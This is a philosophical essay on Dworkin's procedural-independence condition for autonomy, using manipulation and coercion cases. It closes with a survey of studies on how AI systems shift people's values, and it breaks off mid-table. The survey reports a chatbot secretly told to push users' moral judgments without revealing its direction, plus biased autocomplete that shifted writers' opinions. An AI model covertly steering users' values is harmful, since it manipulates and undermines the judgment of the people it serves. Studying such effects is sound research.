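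A victim of deception can usually recover. Once Ana hears the true figures, she can reconsider in the ordinary way. Some manipulation is harder to recover from because it affects how she would reconsider. If the mentor makes her distrust her own judgment and bring every doubt to him, she will hear the true figures only with his commentary.

Manipulators can also get people to approve of something without saying anything about its merits. Greenspan, who sees manipulation as partly like coercion and partly like deception, discusses how Tom Sawyer gets his friends to whitewash a fence by pretending to enjoy it. They know what the job involves, but they pick up his feigned enthusiasm, come to value the work, and even pay him for the chance to do it. A mentor who pretended to love every night shift could pass on an approval of surgery in the same way. By contrast, a child who nags her father for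 ice cream may get it without changing his opinion of ice cream.

Nagging also features in an argument that manipulation need not be covert. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, argues that the targets of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are often well aware of what is happening and give in anyway. This is a convincing objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. It has less force against Colburn, whose test concerns preferences, because someone who knowingly gives in to nagging usually keeps her earlier preferences. Guilt trips are a more serious counterexample to that test, because they can leave the target sincerely believing that she was selfish.

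Sarah Buss doubts that any of this undermines autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that a manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that much manipulation, including some in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Ana does make up her own mind about surgery, but Dworkin's condition applies precisely to people who decide for themselves after someone has interfered with what they use to decide.

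### Can a threat compel approval?

Thalberg observed that most people who give in to a threat, such as a man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint, would endorse their cautious motives at the time and afterwards. This endorsement is real but limited, since the man will want his wallet back if the gun turns out to be a toy.

Now suppose the mentor tells Ana that he will ruin her career unless she sincerely approves of her ambition. She can turn up early, say the right things and hide her doubts. She may even wish she approved, since her life would be easier. But she cannot decide to approve, because approving involves finding something good about the ambition. The threat gives her information about the mentor but no reason to think that surgery is worth wanting. Threats therefore cannot compel approval directly, though they can compel behaviour.

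Coercive persuasion, which is on Dworkin's 1988 list, shows that it can do so indirectly. Suppose a recruit lives in a closed community whose leaders threaten to punish him if he leaves. He sleeps four hours a night and hears only their side. Every evening he must explain to the group why his doubts were selfish, and the group is kind to him when he does it well. After six months the leaders unlock the gate, and he stays, glad that they saved him from his old life.

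The threats kept him there and made him speak, but other things changed his mind. Lack of sleep made him less able to answer arguments, and isolation removed the evidence he would have used to answer them. His own speeches may have helped too. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable when their beliefs and conduct conflict, and they may relieve the discomfort by changing their beliefs. Rinofner-Kreidl proposes using this theory to analyse borderline cases of manipulation, in which the target cooperates in some way. If the theory applies here, moderate pressure may change a recruit's mind more than an open threat would, because a recruit who is openly threatened can attribute what he said to the threat.

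Coercion therefore violates procedural independence by holding someone in place while other influences wear down her judgment or cut off her information, which is not how it violates freedom of action. Those influences would be just as objectionable if she had come voluntarily and stayed out of politeness. Ana's mentor never threatened her, but his coldness, her exhaustion and the absence of people who had quit affected her in much the same way.

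The tests vary in how well they handle the recruit's case. His captors wore down his judgment but did not exactly bypass it. If he knows everything they did and regards it as a kindness, Colburn has to argue that he misunderstands why he agrees. Pugh can object as long as the recruit's new convictions clash with the rest of his character, but that clash will fade as the months pass. The reason-tracking accounts give the clearest answer, since the same six months would have produced the same gratitude whether or not the community's teachings had any merit.

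### Does it matter whether anyone meant to do it?

Suppose Ana had no mentor but trained in a department where nobody mentioned colleagues who had left, conversation stopped when a student expressed doubts, and everyone was always tired. Nobody planned this or wanted anything from her. She could still end up with the same approval that the mentor would have produced, and be just as unable to question it.

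Pugh holds that manipulation and deception can undermine autonomy without anyone intending them, because what matters is their effect on the person's beliefs and desires. Greenspan gives similar examples from ordinary life. People may approve of women only when they take supportive roles, without realising it. A faculty may expect its members to announce their votes at a meeting before the secret ballot, which makes dissent harder even if no one planned it. Klenk also focuses on what manipulators fail to do rather than what they intend, but his account still requires an influencer who could have taken more care.

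Pugh argues that coercion, by contrast, invalidates consent by subjecting a person to someone else's will. He compares Alan, who must either take pills that will make his hair fall out or suffer pain from an illness, with Bernie, who is healthy but must take a similar drug or suffer the same pain at someone else's hands. Their options are equally bad, yet only Bernie's consent seems invalid. Pugh also compares a captain whose ship drifts because she has lost her grip on the helm with a captain who has lost control because somebody else has seized the helm and now decides where she goes.

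This is a good account of what is wrong with being coerced into an act, but it gives no reason to think that an approval is less Ana's own because somebody wanted her to have it. The department would have damaged her judgment as badly as the mentor did, though she could not resent it in the same way. Gorin's would-be liar had bad intentions but left his victim's judgment unharmed. Intention affects how much blame the influencer deserves and what kind of wrong he did, but an endorsement can fail to be independent without it.

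Intention does make influence harder to escape in practice, because deliberate influence adjusts to resistance. A mentor who wants Ana to stay in surgery will notice when his coldness stops working and try flattery instead, whereas the department will carry on as before and she may grow used to it. A process without intentions would be equally hard to escape if it adjusted to her in the same way, and that possibility matters when the influence comes from an AI system.

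### Which tests escape the circle?

The circularity objection is that we can recognise illegitimate influences only by asking whether they undermine autonomy. None of the four tests has to rely on that question. Colburn's test avoids circularity most clearly, because it uses only facts about what explains a preference and what the person could believe about it. Mele's test avoids it if we list the relevant capacities, such as the ability to assess one's values, before asking whether anyone is autonomous. But his test would be circular if "capacities for control" simply meant self-government.

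Reason-tracking accounts and Pugh's account avoid circularity by relying on standards of good reasoning, which do not presuppose a theory of autonomy. But people disagree about these standards, especially about which values anyone has reason to hold. Two observers who disagree about whether severity makes good surgeons may also disagree about whether the mentor, in praising severity, showed Ana a reason or passed on a prejudice. This is still an improvement on circularity, because the observers can at least argue about surgeons and how they learn.

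| Test | Question to ask | Cases it handles | Where it fails | Does it escape the circle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing | Did the influence go around her capacity to assess her values and leave her unable to shed the result? | Brainwashed Beth; the smoker who hires a hypnotist | Pressure that wears judgment down; manipulation of very young children | Yes, if the list of capacities comes first |
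| Covert explanation | Would the true explanation of her approval stop being the explanation if she believed it? | Subliminal advertising; sour grapes; the forgotten photograph of Ben Nevis | Victims who know everything and approve; good arguments from a hated source; lies, if the explanation leaves out the liar's knowledge | Yes |
| Tracking reasons | Did her approval depend, through her own understanding, on how good the reasons were? | The mentor's coldness; one-sided selection of true facts; coercive persuasion | Sound arguments from values that the influencer has already altered | Yes, but it needs a view of what counts as a reason |
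| Controlling influence | Did it leave her with irrational beliefs, without an essential truth, or with a desire that bypassed her beliefs and does not fit her character? | Lies and omissions; shaming a patient; isolated changes to desires | Global manipulation, sudden or gradual | Yes, but it needs a view of rationality |

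## Is the condition too weak, or too strong?

Even if philosophers agreed on a perfect test for illegitimate influence, some critics would find Dworkin's condition too weak, because they think a person can come to approve of her life without illegitimate influence and still not govern it. Others would find it too strong, because they think people can govern themselves well enough even after being manipulated.

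### Two contented wives

Vice describes a wife who sincerely devotes her life to her husband's comfort. She is content and approves of the desire that moves her, but she has never learned that she could live differently. She may have grown up in a place where every wife lived like this, without anyone conditioning her, threatening her or lying to her.

Vice thinks this wife fails procedural independence because she did not control the origin of her desire. By that standard, everyone's earliest values would fail too, since nobody controls where they come from. A more convincing reason is that the wife has nothing to compare her life with. Dworkin's condition protects people's ability to judge their desires, and someone who knows of only one way to live can't judge it very well. If an influence can subvert a person's judgment by keeping her from learning of alternatives, Dworkin can agree that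 the wife's approval is not independent.

He can't say this about the Deferential Wife, an example from Thomas Hill's 1973 essay "Servility and Self-Respect." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* counts her among the hard cases. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job, and thinks her own friendships insignificant compared with it. She seldom forms interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. But she has heard of other ways to live and agrees that women are men's equals. She still believes a wife's proper role is to serve her family, and she is proud of doing it well.

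In *Ghost-Written Lives*, Garnett describes a deferential woman and stipulates that nobody coerces her and that she is not making the best of bad options. He argues that her deference may express her deepest values, and that she may have acquired those values through the same education and socialisation that gave other people theirs. If so, no condition on how her approval came about will distinguish her from anyone else.

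### A butler and an heiress

Vice tests Dworkin's theory on characters from two novels, because Dworkin meant autonomy to describe whole lives and novels portray whole lives in detail. Stevens, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, is an ageing English butler who has devoted himself to dignity, which he takes to mean never letting emotion interrupt his service. He kept serving guests on the night his father died, and he remembers that evening with a sense of triumph. On a journey through post-war England, he thinks at length about what makes a butler great and whether he was right to trust his disgraced employer, but his views end up close to where they began.

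Stevens approves of his values and reflects on them, so Vice concludes that he meets Dworkin's conditions. But he reflects by the standards of the perfect butler, and he sees any feeling that might count against those standards as a lapse. Vice therefore requires "radical reflection", in which a person examines even her most basic standards and takes her unruly feelings seriously as evidence. This doesn't require the ability to discard any value at will. Vice could not easily give up her own vegetarian principles, and she sees nothing wrong with that.

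Stevens less clearly meets the second condition. Vice considers the reply that he fails it because he was a butler's son in a rigid class society, and answers that his upbringing did not dull his critical faculties. But she also holds that he is psychologically incapable of the reflection that autonomy requires. If his upbringing and work made him unable to question the butler's standards, they subverted his faculties where it mattered most, and Dworkin can say that he lacks procedural independence. If he could question those standards but avoids doing so, he is failing to use his judgment, which is sad but not a lack of independence. Vice's case shows that a lot of reflection is poor evidence of independence. Ana could think about surgery every evening and always judge it by a standard her mentor gave her.

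In Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, Isabel Archer, a young American, refuses two suitors to keep her freedom and then inherits a fortune. Madame Merle, a friend she admires, steers her into marrying Gilbert Osmond. Isabel does not know that Merle and Osmond were once lovers, that Merle is the mother of his daughter, or that they want her money. Dworkin's condition explains part of what goes wrong, since Merle and Osmond hid facts that mattered to Isabel's approval of the marriage. But as Vice notes, Osmond never hid his character, and Isabel misread him because she imagined him as a noble man whom she could help. She was also constantly examining her own character at the time, so more reflection of that kind would not have prevented her mistake.

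Some years later, Isabel understands her marriage and learns what Merle did. She travels to England against Osmond's wishes to see her dying cousin. She could stay away for good, but she goes back to Osmond. On Vice's reading, which she admits is controversial, Isabel does so because loyalty to a marriage she chose is part of who she is. Her decision is clear-sighted and her own, but from then on Osmond will largely control how she lives. Vice concludes that autonomy also requires "competence", the ability to act on the results of one's reflection, and that other people can take this away.

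Bernard Berofsky, another philosopher of autonomy, thinks that a slave who struggles against captivity may be autonomous, because his beliefs and desires remain his own even though he can't act on them. Vice answers that a slave may live but cannot lead a life. Both seem right, because whether Isabel's loyalty is her own is a different question from whether she runs her life. Procedural independence concerns only the first question, and in 1988 Dworkin also required some ability to act on one's preferences. Isabel is therefore a counterexample only to the view that independent endorsement is enough for autonomy.

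### Content, self-worth and power

Philosophers who deny that the Deferential Wife is autonomous have proposed several further requirements. Natalie Stoljar proposes one about the content of a person's preferences. In her view, a preference that rests on false and oppressive norms of femininity is not autonomous, however carefully a woman has reflected on it. The Deferential Wife fails this requirement because she accepts a false norm about what women are for.

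Paul Benson first held that autonomy requires an ability to recognise good reasons. He describes an eighteen-year-old student with good grades and many friends who feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and who spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. She reasons well about most things, but the norms of the fashion industry have distorted her view of what she is worth. Benson later required a sense of self-worth instead, arguing that an autonomous person must trust herself enough to take responsibility for her choices. This requirement is hard to apply to the Deferential Wife, who has plenty of pride but takes it all from serving someone else.

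Marina Oshana's requirement concerns a person's social position. She holds that an autonomous person has "de facto power and authority" over the choices that matter to the direction of her life. Someone who hands those choices to another person is not fully autonomous, even if her ability to choose is intact. The Deferential Wife and Isabel fail this test. So does Ana if she decides, after careful thought, to apply wherever her mentor tells her to, although Dworkin would count her as autonomous.

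Theories like Stoljar's are "strongly substantive", meaning they restrict what a person can autonomously prefer. Benson's later theory is "weakly substantive". It allows a person to choose anything, including servitude, but requires her to have an attitude with some moral content, such as self-respect. Sigurdur Kristinsson also argued for a weakly substantive account in "The Limits of Neutrality" (2000).

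In *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) prefers to call these constraints direct and indirect, and illustrates them with Adam and Eve. Under a direct constraint, they might be autonomous only if they don't eat the fruit of one tree. Under an indirect constraint, they can eat it autonomously, but only if they are able to appreciate the reasons for and against eating it.

### Whose idea of a good life?

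Dworkin replies that an autonomous person may be a slave or a saint. He worries that a test based on the content of people's values will favour some ways of life over others, and Uma Narayan's account of the women of the Sufi Pirzadi community in India gives this worry some support. The women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They acknowledge that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety and social standing it gives them. A strongly substantive theorist may have to say that they do not govern themselves, even though they have weighed the disadvantages the theorist has in mind.

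Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, reports Serene Khader's objection that substantive theories invalidate the choices of people who choose the "wrong" kinds of lives. The danger is also practical, because Oshana accepts that strong paternalism is sometimes necessary to preserve the autonomy of a competent person who is putting it at risk. A woman could then lose control of her life to someone who claimed to be protecting her autonomy.

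According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on autonomy, Fabian Freyenhagen replies that a weakly substantive theory can respect pluralism if it relies only on values that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept. Self-respect might be one such value, but Stoljar's judgments about femininity probably wouldn't qualify, since reasonable people disagree about some of them.

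Garnett raises a different problem. If self-government means government by one's self, the Deferential Wife may have it, because deference can be part of her deepest self. A theorist who requires correct values instead has to explain why having them is a form of self-government rather than a separate good.

Garnett's own solution relies on an account of deference. The Deferential Wife treats her husband's wishes as weighty reasons to act, whatever they are. This makes him her ruler in a fairly literal sense, since a ruler's commands are also supposed to count regardless of their content. Garnett concludes that her choice of a deferential life may be fully autonomous, although the life she has chosen is less autonomous. This conclusion fits both reactions to her case without ranking her values against anyone else's.

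Garnett also distinguishes this kind of deference from deference to an expert. Suppose Ana applies wherever her mentor tells her to because he knows the hospitals. If she learned that he had picked a hospital to please a friend, she would stop following his advice, because she was relying on his knowledge and not deferring to his wishes. The Deferential Wife would defer to her husband whether or not he knew anything about the matter.

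### Blindness to facts and blindness to values

Knutzen makes a more general case against formal theories like Dworkin's, which do not require an autonomous person to be able to recognise what is worth choosing. One of his arguments concerns responsibility. We give adults credit or blame for how they run their lives, and we usually let them make their own mistakes. A formal theory can explain why Ana's choices reveal what kind of person she is. But if she could not tell good reasons from bad ones, blaming her for a bad choice would be as odd as criticising the aim of someone throwing darts in a blindfold.

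Knutzen asks us to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. He thinks that learning she is sensitive to the considerations that bear on the choice would give us a much stronger reason not to stop her than learning that her outlook on the world is truly her own. He also points out that parents want their children to have good options and be able to appreciate them, whereas it is less obvious why anyone should want to promote reflective approval for its own sake.

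Another of his arguments compares ignorance of facts with ignorance of values. Someone who smokes without knowing that it is dangerous is less autonomous in smoking than someone who knows. But whether smoking is worth it depends on values as well as facts. A smoker who knows the risks but does not know that her health gives her a reason to stop seems just as ignorant as the first one. Formal theorists therefore have to explain why only ignorance of facts reduces autonomy.

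One possible explanation comes from Knutzen's discussion of factual ignorance. He describes Tal, who gives his sick friend poison from a mislabelled medicine bottle. Tal's ignorance matters because he cares about his friend's health, not just about trying to help, so he has failed by his own standards. Someone with mistaken values can still meet her own standards. The Deferential Wife, for example, wants her husband to be comfortable, and he is. Killmister similarly holds that false factual beliefs tend to impair autonomy but false values do not.

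This explanation only partly works, because most people want their lives to be worthwhile, not just to seem so. If Ana's ambition is worthless, she has failed at something she cares about, much as Tal has. But a theorist who concludes that she is therefore not autonomous must show that the ambition is worthless, and people disagree about that far more than about what is in a bottle.

Dworkin can accept a modest version of Knutzen's view, and he may already be committed to it. He distinguished influences that subvert people's critical faculties from influences that improve them. Nobody can say whether a teacher has improved Ana's judgment without some idea of what good judgment involves, and part of it is the ability to notice considerations that bear on a choice. Requiring this ability is an indirect constraint in Knutzen's sense. Ana can meet it and still choose badly, because it concerns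 whether she can recognise reasons, not whether she acts on them.

Knutzen adds that a theorist could set the required level of ability low, treat everyone above it as equals, and leave open whether the state should promote autonomy. These replies reduce the risk of paternalism, though someone would still have to decide who falls below that level.

### Values that began badly

In *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, Hyun (1999) takes a stricter view than Dworkin. Hyun defines authentic values as those with a history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint, and holds that people are autonomous only when they act on such values. A problem for this view is that many people value things that somebody once forced on them. For example, a conscript may hate army discipline but, years after leaving, be glad of the habits it gave him.

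Dworkin's condition handles such cases well, because the army produced the conscript's habits but not necessarily his later approval of them. The objection that the condition is too strong is more plausible when someone manipulated the approval itself. If Ana's mentor wore her down until she approved of her ambition, the condition may seem to imply that she can never truly approve of it afterwards.

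That would follow only if the first endorsement counted forever. Suppose that at thirty Ana works in another city, with colleagues who owe the mentor nothing. She learns what he did and is angry about it. She considers leaving surgery, spends several months in general practice, and returns because she misses the work and has seen what it does for patients. She approves of her ambition, as she did at eighteen, but her approval now depends on her own experience, so it would be perverse to say that it is still the mentor's. The condition should therefore apply to whatever supports her endorsement now, and the endorsement's history should count as evidence of what that support is.

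Walsh defends a version of this idea. She thinks we should look at people's competence and openness to other perspectives when they make a choice, while they maintain it, and in the future. She describes a woman whose family forced her into an arranged marriage. The woman has since built a partnership she treasures, but she refuses to arrange a marriage for her daughter. Walsh can say that the woman is autonomous in her marriage now without ignoring the coercion at the start.

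The woman's refusal is also evidence of her independence. Her family would presumably want her daughter to marry as she did, so when she refuses, she is judging by a standard they did not give her. The Ana who learned everything at thirty and wrote to thank her mentor approved of both surgery and his methods, and her approval is much weaker evidence. A willingness to condemn the method is some evidence of independence, but it is not proof, since a clever manipulator could teach that too.

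Walsh's approach can also raise too many worries about a person's past. She imagines a college student who chooses nursing after comfortable and fairly independent reflection. Earlier, people had praised the student for helping a sick sibling, and a school counsellor had steered her towards nursing. Walsh thinks these influences may make her choice less autonomous. They might, particularly if they made her regard medicine as a job for men. But people praise most children for something, and Ana's mother also encouraged her to help the sick. Encouragement is a concern only when it makes the alternatives harder to see or judge.

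### Buss on manipulation and affliction

Sarah Buss goes further than Walsh, because she thinks a manipulated person still makes her own choice. In a 2005 paper, she distinguishes a healthy human being from one with an affliction such as "intense pain, fear, anxiety, fatigue, depression, and obsession". On her view, only an affliction severe enough to distort a person's reasoning impairs her self-government.

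On Buss's view, surprisingly, Ana remains autonomous if the mentor lies to her about how rarely surgeons regret their choice. She may not be autonomous if he presses her when she is exhausted and afraid of his silences, because both are on Buss's list. But fatigue and fear matter whatever their cause, so her exhaustion would count just as much if a newborn baby had kept her awake.

The view is attractive partly because it treats most adults as autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia's general entry distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself, from autonomy as an ideal that few people may reach. Basic autonomy must cover most adults, since it protects them from paternalism. If every successful advertisement deprived its audience of basic autonomy, hardly anyone would have it. Buss is right that manipulation rarely deprives people of it.

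Buss's view is less convincing about particular endorsements. The hypnotised Ana and Mele's Beth, the philosopher whose values a team of psychologists replaced, may both be well rested, cheerful and free of pain. Unless hypnosis and brainwashing count as afflictions in themselves, Buss has to say that their approval is as much their own as anyone else's. Dworkin added his second condition to avoid that conclusion. Buss can still be right about Ana's standing as an adult even if Dworkin is right that Ana's opinion of surgery is not her own.

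### Wronging someone and reducing her autonomy

Much of this dispute is easier to settle if we separate what a manipulator does wrong from what his victim loses. Knutzen argues that misinformation reduces a person's autonomy equally, whatever its source. If an enemy had switched the labels on purpose, we could blame the enemy, but Tal would be no more ignorant and have no less control over what he was doing than after an accident. Knutzen allows an exception when the manipulator also comes to dominate his victim, because she is then in his power as well as misinformed.

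The two can come apart in either direction, as these versions of Ana's story show.

| | Her approval of surgery is not independent | Her approval of surgery is independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone wrongs her** | The mentor isolates her and wears her down until every doubt feels like a failing. | The mentor lies about how many surgeons regret their choice, but she would have approved just as much without the lie. |
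| **Nobody wrongs her** | Her department discourages doubt through habits that nobody planned and nobody has noticed. | Her mother takes her to visit sick neighbours and answers her questions honestly. |

If the mentor tries to frighten Ana out of her doubts and she sees through him, she loses no independence, but she can still resent the way he treated her. So what he did wrong can't be that he reduced her independence. Buss's argument that manipulation often leaves autonomy intact therefore does not excuse manipulation, which may be disrespectful whether or not it works.

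A loss of independence also does not by itself give others a right to intervene. Suppose a friend discovers that Ana's approval of surgery came from the mentor's pressure. He can tell her what he knows and introduce her to people who quit. If he secretly withdraws her job applications for her own good, he does to her much of what he objects to in the mentor. The Stanford Encyclopedia's general entry makes a similar point about someone who chooses under severe external pressure. As long as she can still consider her options, overriding her shows less respect than letting her make her own mistakes, even when overriding her is justified.

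### What a defender of Dworkin should concede

A defender should concede to critics who find the condition too weak that independent endorsement is not enough for an autonomous life. Isabel can sincerely approve of returning to Osmond and still have little say in what happens to her afterwards. The defender should also concede that a person needs some knowledge of alternatives and some ability to recognise reasons, because without them she has little judgment for procedural independence to protect. But he need not accept a list of lives that no autonomous person could choose. If the Deferential Wife knows the alternatives and can weigh them, he can say that her choice is her own and still agree with Garnett that her husband controls much of what follows from it.

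Dworkin should concede to those who find the condition too strong that manipulation alone does not show that an endorsement lacks independence. The manipulation may have failed, made no difference, or stopped making a difference years ago. A person also keeps her standing to run her own life when one of her endorsements fails the test. But a later endorsement can replace a manipulated one only if the person has a real opportunity to form it. Ana had that opportunity because she had other colleagues, another city and several months away from surgery. If the mentor had gone with her and discussed each new experience with her every evening, it would be much harder to say that her second endorsement was more independent than her first.

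## How far have AI systems been shown to change what people value?

A chatbot could easily discuss each new experience with Ana every evening, whereas her mentor would have had to follow her to another city to do so. Researchers have started to measure how much such systems change people, so far through short laboratory experiments, tests of writing software, and an analysis of one very large set of real conversations. All of this work concerns large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing and power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

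### Five minutes about right and wrong

The experiment with the boldest claim about values is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people, mostly students in their early twenties, to judge eight short scenarios. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly. In another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. Participants rated how immoral each act was and then how much punishment the person deserved, both on a scale from 1 to 9. After rating an act, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. Between 14 and 16 days later, 47 of them rated all eight acts a third time.

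For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the act itself and had hidden instructions to change the participant's mind. If her first rating was above 5, it tried to make her more lenient by raising points such as the pressure the person was under and whether the harm was reversible. If her rating was below 5, it tried to make her stricter by raising foreseeable harm and the alternatives the person had neglected. If her rating was 5, it chose a direction at random. The instructions described the chatbot as an ethics coach "with neutral position" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four scenarios, the control condition, a second chatbot made friendly conversation about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

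The average ratings of immorality were as follows.

| Condition | First rating | Straight after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The strict condition has fewer participants because many people never rated an act below 5. The changes in the strict and lenient conditions were statistically significant, but the change in the control condition was not. A five-minute chat moved ratings on the nine-point scale by about half a point towards leniency, or by a little over one point towards strictness.

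Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew over the two weeks, but their results are better evidence that it lasted than that it grew. They base the claim of growth on Cohen's *d*, which expresses a change as a multiple of the spread in people's scores and by convention counts as large from 0.8 upwards. Their figures run from 0.7 to 1.6 straight after the chats and from 1.0 to more than 2 at follow-up. But the ratings did not differ significantly between those two occasions. For the strict condition, dividing each change by the pooled standard deviation of the ratings, a common way to calculate *d*, gives about 0.95 both times.

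The evidence that the effect lasted has a weakness. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one later, even if nobody has influenced them. Because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by separating the control scenarios that people had first rated above 5 from those they had rated below 5. Straight after the chats, only the ratings of the discussed acts had moved, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high control ratings fell significantly while the ratings in the lenient condition held steady. The researchers take this as a sign that persuasion persisted, but the fall also brought the control ratings' total change closer to that of the lenient condition. The check compares the first rating with the second and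 the second with the third, but comparing the first with the third would settle whether the effect lasted.

Punishment ratings moved much less. In the strict condition they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then 4.25, and only the last figure differed significantly from the first. In the lenient condition they did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions targeted immorality, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate response built on earlier judgments. This is reasonable, but it counts against describing the result as a change in "foundational moral values". We would expect someone who had come to care less about nepotism in general to want a lighter punishment for the manager. A participant who had only accepted that this particular manager was under pressure might well lower the immorality rating but not the punishment rating.

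Participants rated the two chatbots as about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers inferred from this that participants were unaware of the influence. The researchers did not ask participants directly whether they had noticed it. The inference is weak, because a person can realise that a friend is arguing for one side and still like her.

### A chatbot with no side to take

The control chatbot in Hong Kong never discussed the scenarios, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being pushed from the effect of thinking about an act for five minutes. In a later experiment, reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), the chatbots were instructed not to recommend anything or advocate any value. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas from people seeking advice, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when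 one's partner prefers to stay. Participants wrote advice on each dilemma and then completed a questionnaire about their values. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

Compared with the readers, all three chatbot groups shifted towards personal concerns, such as ambition, and away from social ones, such as obligations to others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium standardised effect (0.37 to 0.51). It had almost vanished by the third dilemma, in the same half-hour session. Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict who shifted.

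So a conversation can change which values people prioritize even when nobody designed it to. It is less clear why the effect in Hong Kong lasted two weeks longer than the one Rahman and colleagues found. Participants in Hong Kong judged the same eight acts each time and could have remembered their earlier conclusions. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma each time and measured general priorities, so their participants had no earlier answer to repeat. The Hong Kong chatbot was also designed to persuade. Either difference could explain why its effect lasted longer, and a study that used both measures after both kinds of conversation could separate the two explanations.

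### Writing with a biased assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant that suggested the next words as they typed, which the researchers had configured to favour one answer. These participants' posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

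Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, with several of the same researchers, published two further experiments in March 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote alone. Another saw an AI assistant's suggestions, which were about 24 words long and favoured testing, and could accept them by pressing a key. A third read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. It was also larger than the effect of reading the list, so new information can't fully explain it.

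The second experiment had 1,097 participants and a stronger design, because the researchers measured participants' opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not move. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift, according to Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. About three-quarters of assistant users called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments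 measured opinions only in the short term.

A warning may work better against a chatbot that argues. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who had been led to see a chatbot as politically biased were less likely to find it persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. A listener can resist a chatbot's claims, but a writer whose assistant finishes her sentences may come to regard its words as her own, which could be why a warning helped her less.

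Williams-Ceci told Dolan that her experiments could not identify the mechanism, but she offered three candidates. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, as Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts. They may infer their opinions from their own essays. Or the suggestions may bring one side's arguments to mind more easily than the other's. These mechanisms would damage a person's judgment to different degrees. In the second, people treat an essay as evidence of their own opinion even though someone else's software supplied part of it. In the third, they are at least weighing considerations, although from a lopsided selection.

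In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this influence happens by interviewing 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and by analysing logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. Suggestions tended to appear while writers were still working out what they thought. The writers then stopped looking for their own ideas and began checking whether they agreed with the suggested one. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms of it because they "weren't wrong". In the logs, people who saw suggestions on a topic were more likely to write about it, even in the sentences they composed themselves.

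The writers felt in full control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. They did judge each suggestion and keep only what they could accept, but the assistant determined which suggestions they saw. Ana's mentor influenced her in much the same way when he told her only facts that favoured surgery.

### Real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of an AI system rather than its effects under experimental conditions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

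They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If a chatbot leads her to think the forest is scrubland, it has distorted her beliefs. If she knows the facts but a conversation pressures her, without her realizing it, into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, it has distorted her value judgment. If her values are intact but she lets the chatbot write a public comment that misstates them, the chatbot has distorted her action.

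Transcripts seldom reveal what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, based on what the user delegated to the AI. A conversation has potential for value judgment distortion when the user delegates moral judgments, and potential for action distortion when she delegates decisions or actions in which her values are at stake. The researchers rated the potential as mild if a user occasionally asked for Claude's opinion on a moral question, moderate if she regularly asked things like whether she was a good person, and severe if she said she trusted only Claude's ethical guidance.

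AI models classified the 1.5 million conversations because there were too many for people to read and the researchers wanted to protect users' privacy. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that the potential had been realised, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades fell within one level of a human's grade. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that confused moderate with severe every time could still meet it, so the rates are best treated as rough estimates.

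Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these approximate figures.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
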